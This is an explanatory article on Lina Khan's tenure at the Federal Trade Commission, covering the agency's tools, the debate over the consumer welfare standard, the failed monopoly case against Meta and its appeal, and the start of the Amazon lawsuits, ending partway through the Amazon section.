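# Lina Khan's Federal Trade Commission, Big Tech and what became of its antitrust agenda

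## What the FTC can do and what Lina Khan wanted it to do

Lina Khan is an American legal scholar who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from June 2021 to January 2025. The FTC is one of two federal agencies that enforce US antitrust law, which targets monopolies, cartels and mergers that harm competition. It also polices deception and unfair treatment of consumers. Before joining the commission, Khan had argued in print that antitrust law, as courts had applied it since about 1980, could not deal with companies like Amazon. Under her, the agency took Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to court. Judges rejected some of this work. Her successors dropped or undid some of it but continued other parts, including the cases against Amazon and Meta.

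### A commission of five

The FTC has up to five commissioners, no more than three of whom may belong to one party. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and they serve staggered seven-year terms. For most of the agency's history, a president could dismiss a commissioner only for cause. That protection ended after President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members in March 2025.

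The FTC needs a majority vote of its commissioners to sue a company, settle with one, or issue a rule or policy statement, and the chair has only one vote. The chair, whom the president picks from among the commissioners, has more power than the others because the chair controls the staff. The chair chooses the heads of the agency's bureaus with the commission's approval, and largely decides which investigations get lawyers and which proposals reach a vote. Khan used this control early, making her acting bureau directors permanent in the September 2021 memo that announced her priorities, as the law firm Kelley Drye noted in *FTC Chair Khan Unveils Her Plans for the Agency*. But she still needed a majority, and after the Democrat Rohit Chopra left that October, the commission had two Democrats and two Republicans until Alvaro Bedoya joined in May 2022.

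The FTC shares antitrust enforcement with the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice. The Division alone can prosecute antitrust crimes such as price fixing. It also enforces the Sherman Act of 1890 directly, while the FTC challenges the same conduct under the FTC Act of 1914. Both agencies enforce the Clayton Act, which covers mergers, and they agree on which of them will investigate a given company. When they divided up the largest technology companies in 2019, the Division took Google and Apple, and the FTC took Amazon and Facebook, now Meta. The Division, not Khan's FTC, therefore brought the government's two monopoly cases against Google.

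### The tools and what each requires

The FTC (2025) describes two ways it can bring a case. In the administrative route, the commissioners vote to issue a complaint once they have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law. An administrative law judge, who works at the agency, then holds a trial with FTC staff as prosecutors and issues an initial decision. Either side can appeal to the commissioners, so the people who voted to bring the case also judge it. A company that loses there can take the case to a federal court of appeals.

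The other route is to ask a federal district judge for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. The injunction can be temporary, to preserve the status quo while the administrative case runs, or, "in proper cases", permanent. The agency cannot use Section 13(b) to get money, because the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, two months before Khan took office, that it does not authorize restitution or the surrender of profits. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Chair Khan outlines priorities in memo to FTC Commissioners* (2021) connects this loss with her emphasis on using every other power the agency had.

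| Tool | What the FTC must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act: unfair methods of competition | Conduct that breaks the Sherman or Clayton Act, or that is otherwise unfair; how far "otherwise" reaches is in dispute | Administrative law judge, commissioners, then a court of appeals; or a district judge |
| Section 5: unfair or deceptive practices | Deception: a material claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Unfairness: substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | As above |
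| Section 2 of the Sherman Act, enforced through Section 5 | Monopoly power in a relevant market, and conduct that won or kept it by shutting out rivals rather than through a better product | As above; the suits against Meta and Amazon went to district judges |
| Section 7 of the Clayton Act | That an acquisition may substantially lessen competition | District judge for a preliminary injunction; administrative law judge for the full case |
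| Premerger notification | Nothing: parties to large deals must file and wait | District judge, if the parties close without filing or waiting |
| 6(b) study | No suspected violation, only questions within the agency's authority | Commissioners issue the order and rule on objections; a district judge enforces it |
| Civil investigative demand | An authorized investigation to which the questions relate | As for a 6(b) study |
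| Consent order | Nothing at the outset, since the company agrees; a breach, if one follows | Commissioners accept it after public comment; a district judge sets penalties for a breach |
| Trade regulation rule | That an unfair or deceptive practice is prevalent | Commissioners, after hearings; courts can review the rule |

The relevant market in a monopoly or merger case is the set of products that compete closely enough for a company's share of them to indicate its power. A company can look dominant in a narrow market and ordinary in a broad one, so the two sides may spend much of a trial arguing over the market's boundaries. Section 7 is easier for the government to meet than Section 2, because the word "may" means the government has to show only a probability of harm, while Section 2 requires proof of power that already exists.

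After the parties to a merger file for review, they normally have to wait 30 days before closing. If the FTC wants more information, it sends a "second request" for documents, and the deal cannot close until a set period after the parties have complied. To stop the deal from closing after that, the FTC has to persuade a judge that it will probably win the full case and that the public interest favours pausing the deal until that case is decided.

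The FTC has two tools for compelling information. It uses a civil investigative demand in a particular investigation to compel documents, testimony and written answers, including from companies abroad. It can use a 6(b) order to compel a written report even when it has no enforcement purpose, and it may publish part of what it learns. If a company refuses to comply with either, the FTC must ask a district court to enforce it. A company that ignores a 6(b) order after a notice of default also owes a penalty for each day beyond a thirty-day grace period.

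Rules matter because a company that breaks Section 5 for the first time generally pays no fine, whereas a knowing violation of a trade regulation rule carries civil penalties from the start. Since 1975, Congress has required the FTC to make such rules through a slow procedure, with hearings and limited rights of cross-examination. That procedure covers only unfair or deceptive practices. Khan wanted to settle, in the agency's favour, the question of whether it can also write rules about *competition* under a single general sentence in Section 6(g) of its statute. In *The End of Antitrust History Revisited* (2020), a review of a book by the law professor Tim Wu, she blamed much of antitrust's trouble on its reliance on judges deciding one case at a time, and proposed that an administrative approach complement or even largely supplant it. The FTC tried this in April 2024 with a rule against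 most non-compete clauses in employment contracts. A federal court struck the rule down that August, holding that the agency had no authority to issue it.

### Consumer welfare and the case against it

The law Khan wanted to change rests on the consumer welfare standard, the view that antitrust should judge conduct by its effect on consumers, chiefly through price, output and quality. Through the 1960s, American courts more often treated concentration itself as a danger and blocked mergers because of the market structure they would produce. Scholars associated with the University of Chicago criticized that approach for protecting inefficient firms. Robert Bork's book *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) argued that consumer welfare was antitrust law's only legitimate goal, and within a year the Supreme Court adopted the phrase.

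The phrase "consumer welfare" has never had a single meaning. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2018) points out in *Whatever Did Happen to the Antitrust Movement?* that Bork counted producers' gains as well as consumers'. By Bork's measure, a practice that earns sellers $100 and costs buyers $60 raises consumer welfare by $40. Hovenkamp counts only the buyers, so by his measure the same practice lowers it by $60. He defends this version partly because it spares judges from weighing one group's gains against another's losses.

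Khan belongs to a school that rejects both versions. It is named after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who wanted economic power widely distributed, and Khan's *The New Brandeis Movement* presented it as a break with the Chicago school. Its members hold that antitrust exists to limit concentrated private power itself, because such power threatens workers, suppliers, new businesses and democratic government as well as shoppers. They rely on legislative history, noting that Senator John Sherman defended his bill in 1890 by comparing monopolists to kings, at a time when prices were stable or falling.

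*Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), which Khan wrote as a law student at Yale, gave the movement its best-known case. Khan argued that the ordinary antitrust test was flawed because it identifies harm only after a company has begun to use its power on consumers, when competition is already hard to restore. Amazon did well by that test because it cut prices and customers loved it.

Her main target was the law of predatory pricing, in which a company sells below cost to drive out rivals. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to prove likely "recoupment", and they have rarely won since. If a company loses $100 million in a price war, the plaintiff must show that the company could later hold prices far enough above the competitive level, for long enough, to earn back that sum and the time value of the money. The requirement rests on a Chicago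 School argument that predation is irrational because the losses are certain, the reward is doubtful, and high prices will attract new competitors.

Khan replied that it makes sense for an online platform to take losses to gain market share, provided that investors will fund them, as Amazon's did. Such a service becomes more useful as more people use it, and each sale adds data that helps it make the next, so an early lead tends to grow. A smaller rival without such investors has to sell itself or leave the market.

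The first of Khan's two examples was Amazon's pricing of e-books. When it launched the Kindle reader in 2007, Amazon sold bestselling e-books for $9.99, less than it paid publishers, and it held about 90% of e-book sales through 2009. The Justice Department investigated and saw no predatory pricing, because Amazon's e-book business as a whole made money. Khan thought the department had overlooked the purpose of the discounts, which was to draw readers to a device whose format tied them to Amazon for later purchases.

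The other case was Quidsi, the owner of Diapers.com, which turned down an approach from Amazon in 2009. Amazon then cut its prices on baby products by up to 30%, and whenever Quidsi changed its prices, Amazon's software immediately cut Amazon's further. Quidsi's executives calculated that Amazon was on course to lose $100 million on diapers in three months. They sold to Amazon, and the FTC allowed the deal. Within about a year Amazon had closed its discount programme for parents to new members, and it later reopened the programme with smaller discounts.

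Khan's other criticism was that Amazon had conflicts of interest. It runs a marketplace for outside merchants and also sells goods there itself, so it competes with its own customers. It can see what shoppers buy from those merchants, and even what they search for but don't find. Khan described a merchant whose sales of stuffed-animal pillows fell from up to 100 a day to 20 after Amazon offered the same product with better placement on the site. She conceded that ordinary shops also copy successful brands, but they see only what people buy. Amazon had also used its size to win steep discounts from carriers, which raised their rates for independent sellers. The higher rates gave those sellers a reason to pay Amazon to ship for them, making them more dependent on it. All of this can happen without raising prices in the short run.

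Khan considered three remedies. Courts could presume that a dominant platform, perhaps one with more than 40% of a market, is engaging in predatory pricing when it sells below cost, unless the company proves a business justification. The law could bar dominant platforms from competing with the businesses that depend on them, much as banking law separates banks from commerce. Or the government could accept that these markets tend toward monopoly and regulate the platforms like railroads or utilities, requiring them to serve everyone on equal terms.

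### Can a retailer recoup?

Hovenkamp's best objection is that Khan never explains how a retailer that does not manufacture its goods could recover its losses from predatory pricing by raising prices later. He doesn't say why this would be difficult, but if Amazon marks up diapers that Procter & Gamble makes, any other shop can order the same diapers and sell them for less. Worse, he thought, she denied that predation required a later price rise at all, and so confused it with investment. A company that loses money for years to build warehouses and win customers may be doing just what competition is supposed to encourage. He also saw a political drawback in the wider movement, whose programme would in practice raise prices to protect small firms.

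Khan's article predates Hovenkamp's criticism but answers more of it than he allows. She proposed that Amazon could recover its losses on other products, such as obscure or scholarly books, or by charging higher fees to the publishers who depend on it. It could also tailor prices to individual shoppers, so that no general increase would be visible. She argued that opening an online shop is cheap but drawing traffic to it is expensive, and that no new diaper seller with Amazon's reach had emerged even after the discounts shrank. The high price investors paid for shares in a barely profitable company suggested to her that they expected it to recoup its losses.

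The evidence that Amazon used these mechanisms to recoup its losses is thin. Khan acknowledged that the reports on book prices were anecdotal and that no public evidence showed Amazon setting personalised prices. Prices did rise after Quidsi disappeared as a rival, but she did not show that the increase repaid the losses. Amazon's high share price is even weaker evidence, since investors may have been betting on its cloud computing business or its efficiency. Khan does offer an account of recoupment, contrary to Hovenkamp's claim, but he is right that she does not demonstrate it. Her proposal to drop the recoupment requirement for dominant platforms makes sense if recoupment is practically impossible to prove. But the business-justification defence would then be the only way to distinguish predation from investment, and she only sketched it. It would, for instance, excuse a company that expected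 its costs to fall or one that was matching a competitor's price.

Khan and Hovenkamp never settled their disagreement over recoupment. *The Ideological Roots of America's Market Power Problem* (Khan, 2018) criticizes a draft of Hovenkamp's article for its disdain for public interest in antitrust but does not address the issue. Other critics disputed Khan's facts. *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reexamined the Quidsi story, found lively competition in online diaper sales, and concluded that Amazon's pricing had benefited consumers. Joshua Wright, a former FTC commissioner who had consulted for Amazon, popularized the label "hipster antitrust". The FTC's 2023 complaint against Amazon did not depend on below-cost pricing.

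### From the House to the chair

The conflict-of-interest argument was better received in Washington. In June 2019 the antitrust subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee opened a bipartisan investigation of digital markets, and Khan joined its staff as counsel. The subcommittee held hearings on the press, innovation, and data and privacy, and demanded documents from Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. In October 2020 the Democratic majority's staff published a report of about 450 pages, which concluded that all four companies held monopoly power. Its recommendations included Khan's own remedy of separating dominant platforms from the businesses that compete on them. Congress did not enact that remedy, so an FTC chair who agreed with the report's conclusions would have to work with the statutes described above.

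President Biden nominated Khan in March 2021. On June 15 the Senate confirmed her by 69 votes to 28, with support from both parties, and Biden made her chair the same day. Kovacic (2021), a former FTC chairman, wrote that such a realignment had seemed improbable only five years earlier, and looked to the reformers' writing and advocacy to explain it.

Khan put her programme in writing on September 22, 2021, in a memo to the commissioners and staff titled "Vision and Priorities for the FTC". The memo was not binding, as the law firm Winston & Strawn noted in *FTC Chair Lina Khan Issues "Priorities" Memo* (2021). Much of it applied her scholarship to the agency's work. According to Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Chair Lina Khan Outlines Agency Priorities and Objectives* (2021), staff were to look for harm to workers and independent businesses as well as to consumers, and to target the structures and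 incentives behind bad conduct rather than single incidents. *FTC Chair Khan Highlights Key Policy Priorities Going Forward* (Reinhart, Sunshine and colleagues, 2021) lists her three policy priorities as mergers, dominant intermediaries and restrictive contract terms, and calls them somewhat abstract.

Khan's priorities soon became more concrete. "Dominant intermediaries" describes Amazon's position between merchants and shoppers, and the non-compete rule targeted a restrictive contract term. Epstein Becker Green's *Chair Khan's Priorities* records that she promised to rewrite the government's merger guidelines with the Justice Department and to examine private equity's role in mergers. The new guidelines, issued in 2023, lowered the level of concentration at which the agencies presume harm.

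Khan had begun changing the FTC's approach to Section 5 before the memo. Since 2015, the FTC had applied the ban on unfair methods of competition using "a framework similar to the rule of reason", as quoted in JD Supra's *FTC's New Section 5 Policy Statement*. Courts use the rule of reason to weigh a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. Under the FTC's policy, Section 5 therefore added little to the Sherman Act. On July 1, 2021, two weeks after Khan took office, she and the other two Democratic commissioners voted to rescind the policy.

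The FTC issued the replacement on November 10, 2022. According to The National Law Review, the commission declared that Section 5 reaches beyond the Sherman and Clayton Acts to unfair conduct that tends to harm competitive conditions. To count as unfair, conduct had to be coercive, exploitative, deceptive or similar, and it had to tend to harm those conditions. The FTC would not always need to define a market or prove that harm had occurred. One example was a series of acquisitions by one company, each lawful alone, that together cause the harm antitrust law exists to prevent. Baker McKenzie's *United States Federal Trade Commission expanding scope of unfair competition* cited this example as a sign that lawful acts might now add up to a violation.

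The commission adopted its Section 5 policy statement by three votes to one. According to Morgan Lewis' *Federal Trade Commission Announces Expanded Enforcement Authority Under Section 5* (2022), Christine Wilson, the Republican who dissented, compared being accused under it to drawing the Monopoly card that sends a player directly to jail. She had a point, because a business cannot easily comply if it cannot tell in advance what "exploitative" means. But the comparison overstated the commission's power. A policy statement explains how the agency reads its statute and does not bind judges, and courts had thrown out ambitious Section 5 cases in the 1980s for lack of a clear standard. In its monopoly suits against Meta and Amazon, Khan's FTC relied mainly on the older test under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which requires a defined market and proof of monopoly power.

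## The monopoly case against Meta over Instagram and WhatsApp

The FTC lost its suit against Meta in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Facebook and Instagram compete with TikTok and YouTube, and that Meta has no monopoly in the market they share. The FTC, now under Republican leadership, has appealed.

### A case Khan inherited

The FTC sued Facebook, as Meta was then called, in December 2020. *FTC appeals ruling in Meta antitrust case over Instagram, WhatsApp deals* (Godoy, 2026) describes the suit as part of a crackdown on large technology companies that President Trump began in his first term. Facebook had bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 for about $1 billion and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014 for about $19 billion. The FTC had reviewed both deals at the time and did not block either.

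The FTC now alleged that Facebook had held a monopoly since 2011 and had protected it by buying the two companies most likely to break it. The complaint quoted a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". Instagram was already a social network, and the FTC believed Facebook feared WhatsApp would become one. On this theory, the purchases hurt users because competition from an independent Instagram would have forced Facebook to offer them a better service, such as one with fewer ads or better privacy. The agency wanted the court to make Facebook sell both businesses.

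The FTC defined the market as "personal social networking services", meaning apps that people use to keep up with friends and family. It included only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. It left out TikTok and YouTube, arguing that people open them for entertainment. Both sides agreed that WhatsApp was also outside the market, so it mattered only as a possible future competitor.

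Boasberg dismissed the complaint in June 2021, two weeks after Khan became chair. He doubted the FTC's definition of the market but thought it was adequate for that stage. He dismissed the case because the agency had offered almost nothing to support its claim that Facebook dominated that market. The FTC filed a fuller complaint in August, and Khan voted for it although Meta had petitioned to disqualify her. In January 2022 Boasberg let the claim about the acquisitions go ahead but warned that the agency might face "a tall task" in proving it. He gave a similar warning in November 2024, when he sent the case to trial. The trial opened in April 2025, under Khan's successor, Andrew Ferguson, and lasted more than six weeks.

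### Why the FTC had to prove a monopoly in 2025

Boasberg ruled on November 18, 2025, and reissued his decision in December with fewer redactions. He decided the case on monopoly power alone and did not rule on Meta's conduct (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025), so the decision leaves open whether Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp to get rid of competitors.

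The date mattered because the FTC had sued directly in federal court under Section 13(b), which allows a suit when the agency has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg held that the requirement of a current or imminent violation applies throughout a case and that only the burden of proof changes. The FTC needs reason to believe there is such a violation when it sues, a stronger showing to win a preliminary injunction, and proof to win a permanent one.

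The agency argued that a past violation should be enough if it was still harming competition. Boasberg replied that such a law might be sensible, but Congress had not passed it. *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Skadden, calls the timing critical to the decision because Meta could win even if it had been a monopoly in the past.

The FTC can still challenge old mergers under this reading, but the company must have monopoly power when the case comes to trial. Boasberg had held in 2021 that a company can continue to violate the law by keeping a competitor it bought years earlier.

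### The price of a free app

The most direct proof of monopoly power is a price well above the competitive level. Facebook and Instagram have always been free, so the FTC argued that Meta had in effect raised the price by making the apps worse. It pointed to the growing number of ads and the shrinking number of posts from friends. Ads tripled as a share of posts in Facebook's mobile feed between 2014 and 2022.

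Boasberg agreed that users dislike ads, but the evidence suggested that they don't dislike them much. When Facebook removed all ads for a small group of users, they spent only 7% more time on it. In Europe, where Meta has to offer versions without ads for about €6 to €8 a month, fewer than one user in 10,000 paid. The ads had also become more relevant, judging by how often people bought something after seeing one.

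The evidence on friends' posts also hurt the FTC's case. Facebook showed some users 20% more of these posts and others 20% fewer, and time on the app barely changed in either group. Instagram separately tested Reels, short videos that an algorithm picks for each user, mostly from strangers. Users with Reels spent about 48% more time on Instagram than a control group without them.

In surveys that supported the FTC's case, users said they wanted to see more of their friends, and their opinion of Meta had fallen over the years. Boasberg gave more weight to what people did, and found that their opinion of the company mostly followed the news about it. That approach has a weakness, because people can spend a lot of time on an app they don't value highly, and that time is what Meta sells to advertisers. Boasberg also compared today's apps with those of ten years ago, whereas the FTC's theory concerned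 the apps that competition would have produced. He acknowledged that Meta's apps might have improved and still be worse than they would be with more competition. But he considered that hard to prove directly, and said the FTC first had to show that Meta was a monopoly.

The agency's other direct evidence was Meta's high profits. Good management or successful risks could also explain them, and the FTC's experts had not tested those explanations. Meta's projected returns had also risen as its business moved towards video, where the FTC said Meta faced more competition.

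### Where users go instead

That left the indirect route of defining a market and measuring Meta's share of it. To define a market, courts usually ask whether a single company that controlled a group of products could profitably raise their price by about 5%. If it could, the group is a market. If too many customers would switch to something else, the market has to include the alternative. For free apps, the equivalent question is whether Meta could profitably make Facebook and Instagram about 5% worse, or whether users would spend too much of their time elsewhere.

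Nobody had measured that directly, so Boasberg relied on cases in which an app became costly or disappeared. He thought the best evidence came from an experiment by John List, an economist working for Meta. List tracked the phones of 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from their Facebook or Instagram use. Those who were paid cut their use by about two-thirds.

List then had to separate substitutes from apps that people use a lot anyway. Someone who spends 10% of their phone time on YouTube might spend 10% of any freed time there out of habit. List therefore divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of phone time, so habit alone would produce a ratio of 1. Among people who cut back on Facebook, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat. Among those who cut back on Instagram, it was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5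 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat. TikTok and YouTube, which the FTC had left out of the market, had higher ratios in both groups than Snapchat, which it had included.

Several outages and bans gave similar results:

- **Meta's outage, October 2021.** When Meta's apps went down for several hours, TikTok gained the most time and YouTube came second. Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok.
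- **India's ban on TikTok, 2020.** Nine months after the ban, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram. In a weighted average of other countries, which List built to match India's earlier usage, Facebook time had not changed and Instagram time had risen by about 25%.
- **TikTok's shutdown in the United States, January 2025.** TikTok went offline for about half a day. Americans used Instagram 58% to 72% more than on earlier weekends, and Facebook 10% to 12% more.
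- **YouTube's outage, 2018.** In the 90 minutes that YouTube was down, time on Facebook rose by 7%.

None of this shows what users would do if Meta made its apps slightly worse, because a ban removes an app altogether and List's payments worked like a large price rise. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which supports the FTC on appeal, objects that Boasberg treated such shifts in how users spend their time as decisive. Bored people may turn to any app when their usual one is down. But List's ratios correct for some of that, and the FTC offered no measurements of its own.

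The FTC's main answer was the "Cellophane fallacy", named after a 1956 Supreme Court case about plastic wrap. A monopolist raises its price until customers start to leave, so at that price even poor substitutes look like competition. Boasberg replied in part that this was a danger only if Meta was a monopoly, which the FTC had not shown. That reply is close to circular, because the fallacy is a reason to distrust the evidence used to decide whether Meta is a monopoly. His better reply was the evidence from India and from TikTok's shutdown. In both cases users moved to Meta's apps, which an inflated price would have made less likely.

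### How little comes from friends

The FTC's market definition also depended on Facebook and Instagram being places to see friends' content. By January 2025 Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook viewing such content, a share that had fallen by almost a quarter in two years. On Instagram the share was 7%, after falling by more than a third. Most of the remaining time went to strangers' videos, and Meta's Reels look almost identical to videos on TikTok and YouTube Shorts.

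Boasberg traced the shift to several causes. People had bought smartphones and begun using group chats. Mobile data had become fast and cheap enough for video, and AI could pick out clips each user would enjoy from among millions. Users' friend lists had filled up with people they no longer cared about, and posting in public had gone out of fashion. On a given day, only about one in 20 active Facebook users posts something original in the feed. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, and Meta added Reels to Instagram in 2020 to compete with it.

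The FTC argued that Meta had simply entered a second market. If a town's only supermarket starts selling pet food, it competes with pet shops, but people still have nowhere else to buy groceries. This reasoning fails if customers treat the second product as a substitute for the first, and Boasberg found that Meta's users had done something like this. They were leaving for TikTok before Reels existed, when Meta's apps still showed them mostly friends' posts.

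Some evidence favoured the FTC. People in the industry mostly agreed that TikTok and YouTube are worse for keeping up with friends, and TikTok users spend only about 1% of their time in its tab for friends' videos. Boasberg accepted that the apps differ but thought the competition between them mattered more.

### Meta's share of three markets

Boasberg measured market share mainly by time spent, since most people use several of these apps and more time means more ads. Meta's share depends heavily on which apps are included in the market.

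| Apps in the market | Meta's share of time | Meta's share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and MeWe (the FTC's market) | No figure in the opinion | No figure in the opinion |
| Those four and TikTok | 54% (FTC's expert); 42% (outside data) | 59% monthly, 62% daily (FTC's expert); 56% daily (outside data) |
| Those four, TikTok and YouTube | About 30% | No figure in the opinion |

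Suppose Americans spend 100 hours on the five apps in the middle row. According to the outside data, they spend 42 of those hours on Meta's apps. If adding YouTube lowers Meta's share to 30%, YouTube must account for about 40 more hours, because 42 is 30% of 140. Meta's share falls by 12 percentage points even though its hours stay the same.

A share of 30% is too low for a monopoly under any accepted test. Boasberg conceded that including YouTube was debatable, so he also considered the market without it. The outside data contained errors, and even the FTC's expert put Meta's share at only 54%. Judge Learned Hand wrote in *Alcoa*, a leading 1945 case, that it was doubtful whether 60% or 64% would be enough, and one appeals court has noted that the Supreme Court has never found monopoly power below 75%. Measuring share by time spent does exaggerate the importance of video apps, because videos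 take longer to watch than photos take to view. But Meta's share of users was also only about 60%. The FTC therefore had to keep TikTok out of the market to win.

### Did delay lose the case?

One explanation for the defeat is that the FTC had a good case but brought it too late. Boasberg gave this explanation some support by writing that personal social networking may have been a separate market in 2020, when the FTC sued, and that his 2021 and 2022 rulings on whether to dismiss the case did not mention TikTok. An FTC spokesman quoted in Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026) said Meta's market power was "on full display" in 2020.

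But TikTok was already a problem for the FTC's theory by then. It had 93 million monthly users in the United States in September 2020, three months before the suit, compared with more than 170 million in early 2025. Meta's usage in the first half of 2020 was 5% lower than it had expected, partly because of TikTok. Meta's expert put the company's share of a market that included TikTok at 58% in 2022, only four points above the FTC expert's figure for 2025. An earlier trial would have helped the FTC only if the agency had persuaded the judge to leave TikTok out of the market. It would have had a better chance of doing so before Reels made the apps so alike, but users were already switching.

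The delay that most hurt the FTC's case came before TikTok arrived in 2018, and so before Khan's time. The FTC could have challenged the purchases in 2012 or 2014 under the Clayton Act's easier test. An early challenge would have avoided the question of TikTok, though the FTC would have had to predict that Instagram would become a serious competitor.

The FTC could also have brought an administrative case in 2020. Section 5(b) of its statute allows one against a company that "has been or is" using unfair methods of competition, which covers past conduct. By suing in federal court instead, the agency avoided a trial before its own judge but had to rely on Section 13(b), which is written in the present tense.

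The American Economic Liberties Project's *Judge Boasberg's Meta Decision Highlights a Judiciary Unwilling to Enforce the Law* (2025) blames the judge instead, accusing him of ignoring overwhelming evidence of Meta's power. But he discussed the evidence at length, much of it from Meta's internal documents. Delay made the market the FTC had defined harder to defend, but the agency also failed to show that users treated it as separate.

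### The appeal

The FTC announced its appeal on January 20, 2026, and filed its opening brief on May 22. It argues that the words "is violating, or is about to violate" govern when it may sue, and that a court should judge monopoly power as of the date it sues. Suppose a company has 80% of a market when the FTC sues and 50% at trial. The FTC would probably lose on Boasberg's reading, but on its own reading the company can still be liable, and the judge then considers whether any remedy makes sense in the changed market.

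According to the brief, as quoted in MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026), no other court has required proof of a violation at the time of the decision. Boasberg had cited a 2023 ruling from his own court, *FTC v. Surescripts*, which he thought did require it.

Twenty-eight states, Republican and Democratic, and the District of Columbia support the FTC. In the Texas Office of the Attorney General's *Brief for Texas, Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado, the District of Columbia, Delaware, Florida* (2026), they point out that when states or private companies seek antitrust injunctions, courts look at market power around the date of the complaint. In one such case, filed in 2009, the court examined the years 2006 to 2009. The states warn that Boasberg's rule rewards defendants for stalling. They also say a finding of liability is useful even without a remedy,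 because other companies learn from it what the law forbids.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed on August 27 in support of Meta, answers that the states sue under a law without the words "is violating". It notes that the Supreme Court pointed out that Section 13(b) lacks the words "has violated" in *AMG*, the decision that ended the FTC's power to recover money under that section. The FTC asked Congress to add them in April 2021. The House passed a bill to do so, but it died in the Senate, and a member of Congress introduced another in July 2026. On stalling, the Chamber says the FTC could have asked for a preliminary injunction. It adds that companies could never treat a merger as final if the government could undo it over market conditions that no longer exist.

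The Chamber's reading of the text is stronger, but its precedents do not settle the matter. *AMG* concerned monetary relief. The Chamber also relies on a 2024 decision in which the same appeals court read similar words in the law on foreign agents to exclude past conduct, but the conduct in that case had ended years before the government sued, whereas the FTC says Meta was breaking the law when the agency filed its case. The failed bill shows that the agency saw a weakness in its powers, which is awkward for it now, but the bill is little evidence of what Congress meant when it passed Section 13(b) in 1973.

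In its own brief, also from August, Meta stresses the facts. It told the court that friends' posts make up less than 15% of what users see in Facebook's news feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). These figures cover posts in the main feed, while the 17% and 7% figures cover time across the whole apps. They are hard to attack on appeal because appeals courts overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error. *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported that observers expected the ruling to be difficult to challenge.

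The FTC's supporters also argue from Meta's conduct. MLex's *American Antitrust Institute backs US FTC's case against Meta on appeal* (2026) quotes the institute's view that a company without monopoly power has no reason to spend billions on young competitors, since it would still face other competitors. The purchases are some evidence of Facebook's power in 2012 and 2014, but not of its power in 2025. A company may also pay a high price for a business because it expects that business to grow.

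Even if the FTC wins on timing, it will still have to prove that Meta had a monopoly in 2020, a question Boasberg never decided. It would then have to justify breaking up the company in a market where TikTok and YouTube are strong.

### If the timing rule stands

Khan had argued that a platform's early lead tends to grow and that competition is hard to restore once lost. TikTok's success counts against that as a general rule. But TikTok recommends strangers' videos, so it didn't need to overcome Facebook's main advantage, which was that users' friends were already there. A new app for sharing with friends would still face the problem Khan described.

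The timing rule would matter even more for AI developers. Almost five years passed between the FTC's first complaint and the verdict, while leading AI models can lose their position within months. To win a monopoly case against an AI developer under Section 13(b), the FTC would have to define a market that still made sense at trial and prove that the developer still dominated it. A strong new competitor could end the case, even if the developer had bought or shut out others. The rule could also help the FTC against a company whose power grew after the complaint. It would not apply to the Justice Department or the states, and it would not stop the FTC from challenging a merger before it closes.

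The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the Chamber of Commerce filed its brief in late August. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported on October 6 that the FTC had filed its reply in the autumn, again asking the court to reinstate the suit. Boasberg's judgment stands while the appeal is pending, and Meta keeps Instagram and WhatsApp.

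## The lawsuits against Amazon

Khan's monopoly case against Amazon has not yet gone to trial. The FTC and 17 states sued in September 2023, and Judge John Chun of the federal district court in Seattle plans to begin a trial without a jury on March 29, 2027. Khan's successors have continued the suit. They also settled her separate case over Prime, Amazon's subscription service, for $2.5 billion, and filed a new suit over advertising in August 2026.

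### The two markets

Shepardson of Reuters reported that the monopoly suit followed a four-year investigation, so the FTC began looking into Amazon during Trump's first term. The commission voted 3–0 to sue. All three members were Democrats, including Khan, whom Amazon had petitioned to disqualify.

The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that Amazon has a monopoly in two markets. The first is online superstores, which sell a wide range of goods. This market excludes physical shops and websites that specialize in one kind of product. The second is the services that online marketplaces sell to outside merchants, chiefly access to shoppers. The FTC cites an industry estimate that Amazon sells more than the next fifteen largest American online retailers combined.

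The two businesses strengthen each other. Shoppers attract sellers, the sellers' products attract more shoppers, and the shoppers leave reviews and data that Amazon can use. Amazon calls this cycle its flywheel. A rival that won enough shoppers or sellers could start a similar cycle, and the FTC accuses Amazon of illegally preventing that. The agency says Amazon punishes sellers who charge less on other sites and makes sellers use its warehouses and delivery service if they want to reach Prime members.

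### How a penalty on Amazon can raise prices elsewhere

Until 2019, Amazon's contracts barred American sellers from offering their goods for less anywhere else. Amazon had already dropped the clause in Europe after regulators began investigating, and it did the same in the United States after a senator called for antitrust scrutiny. The FTC alleges that Amazon then enforced the same policy by other means.

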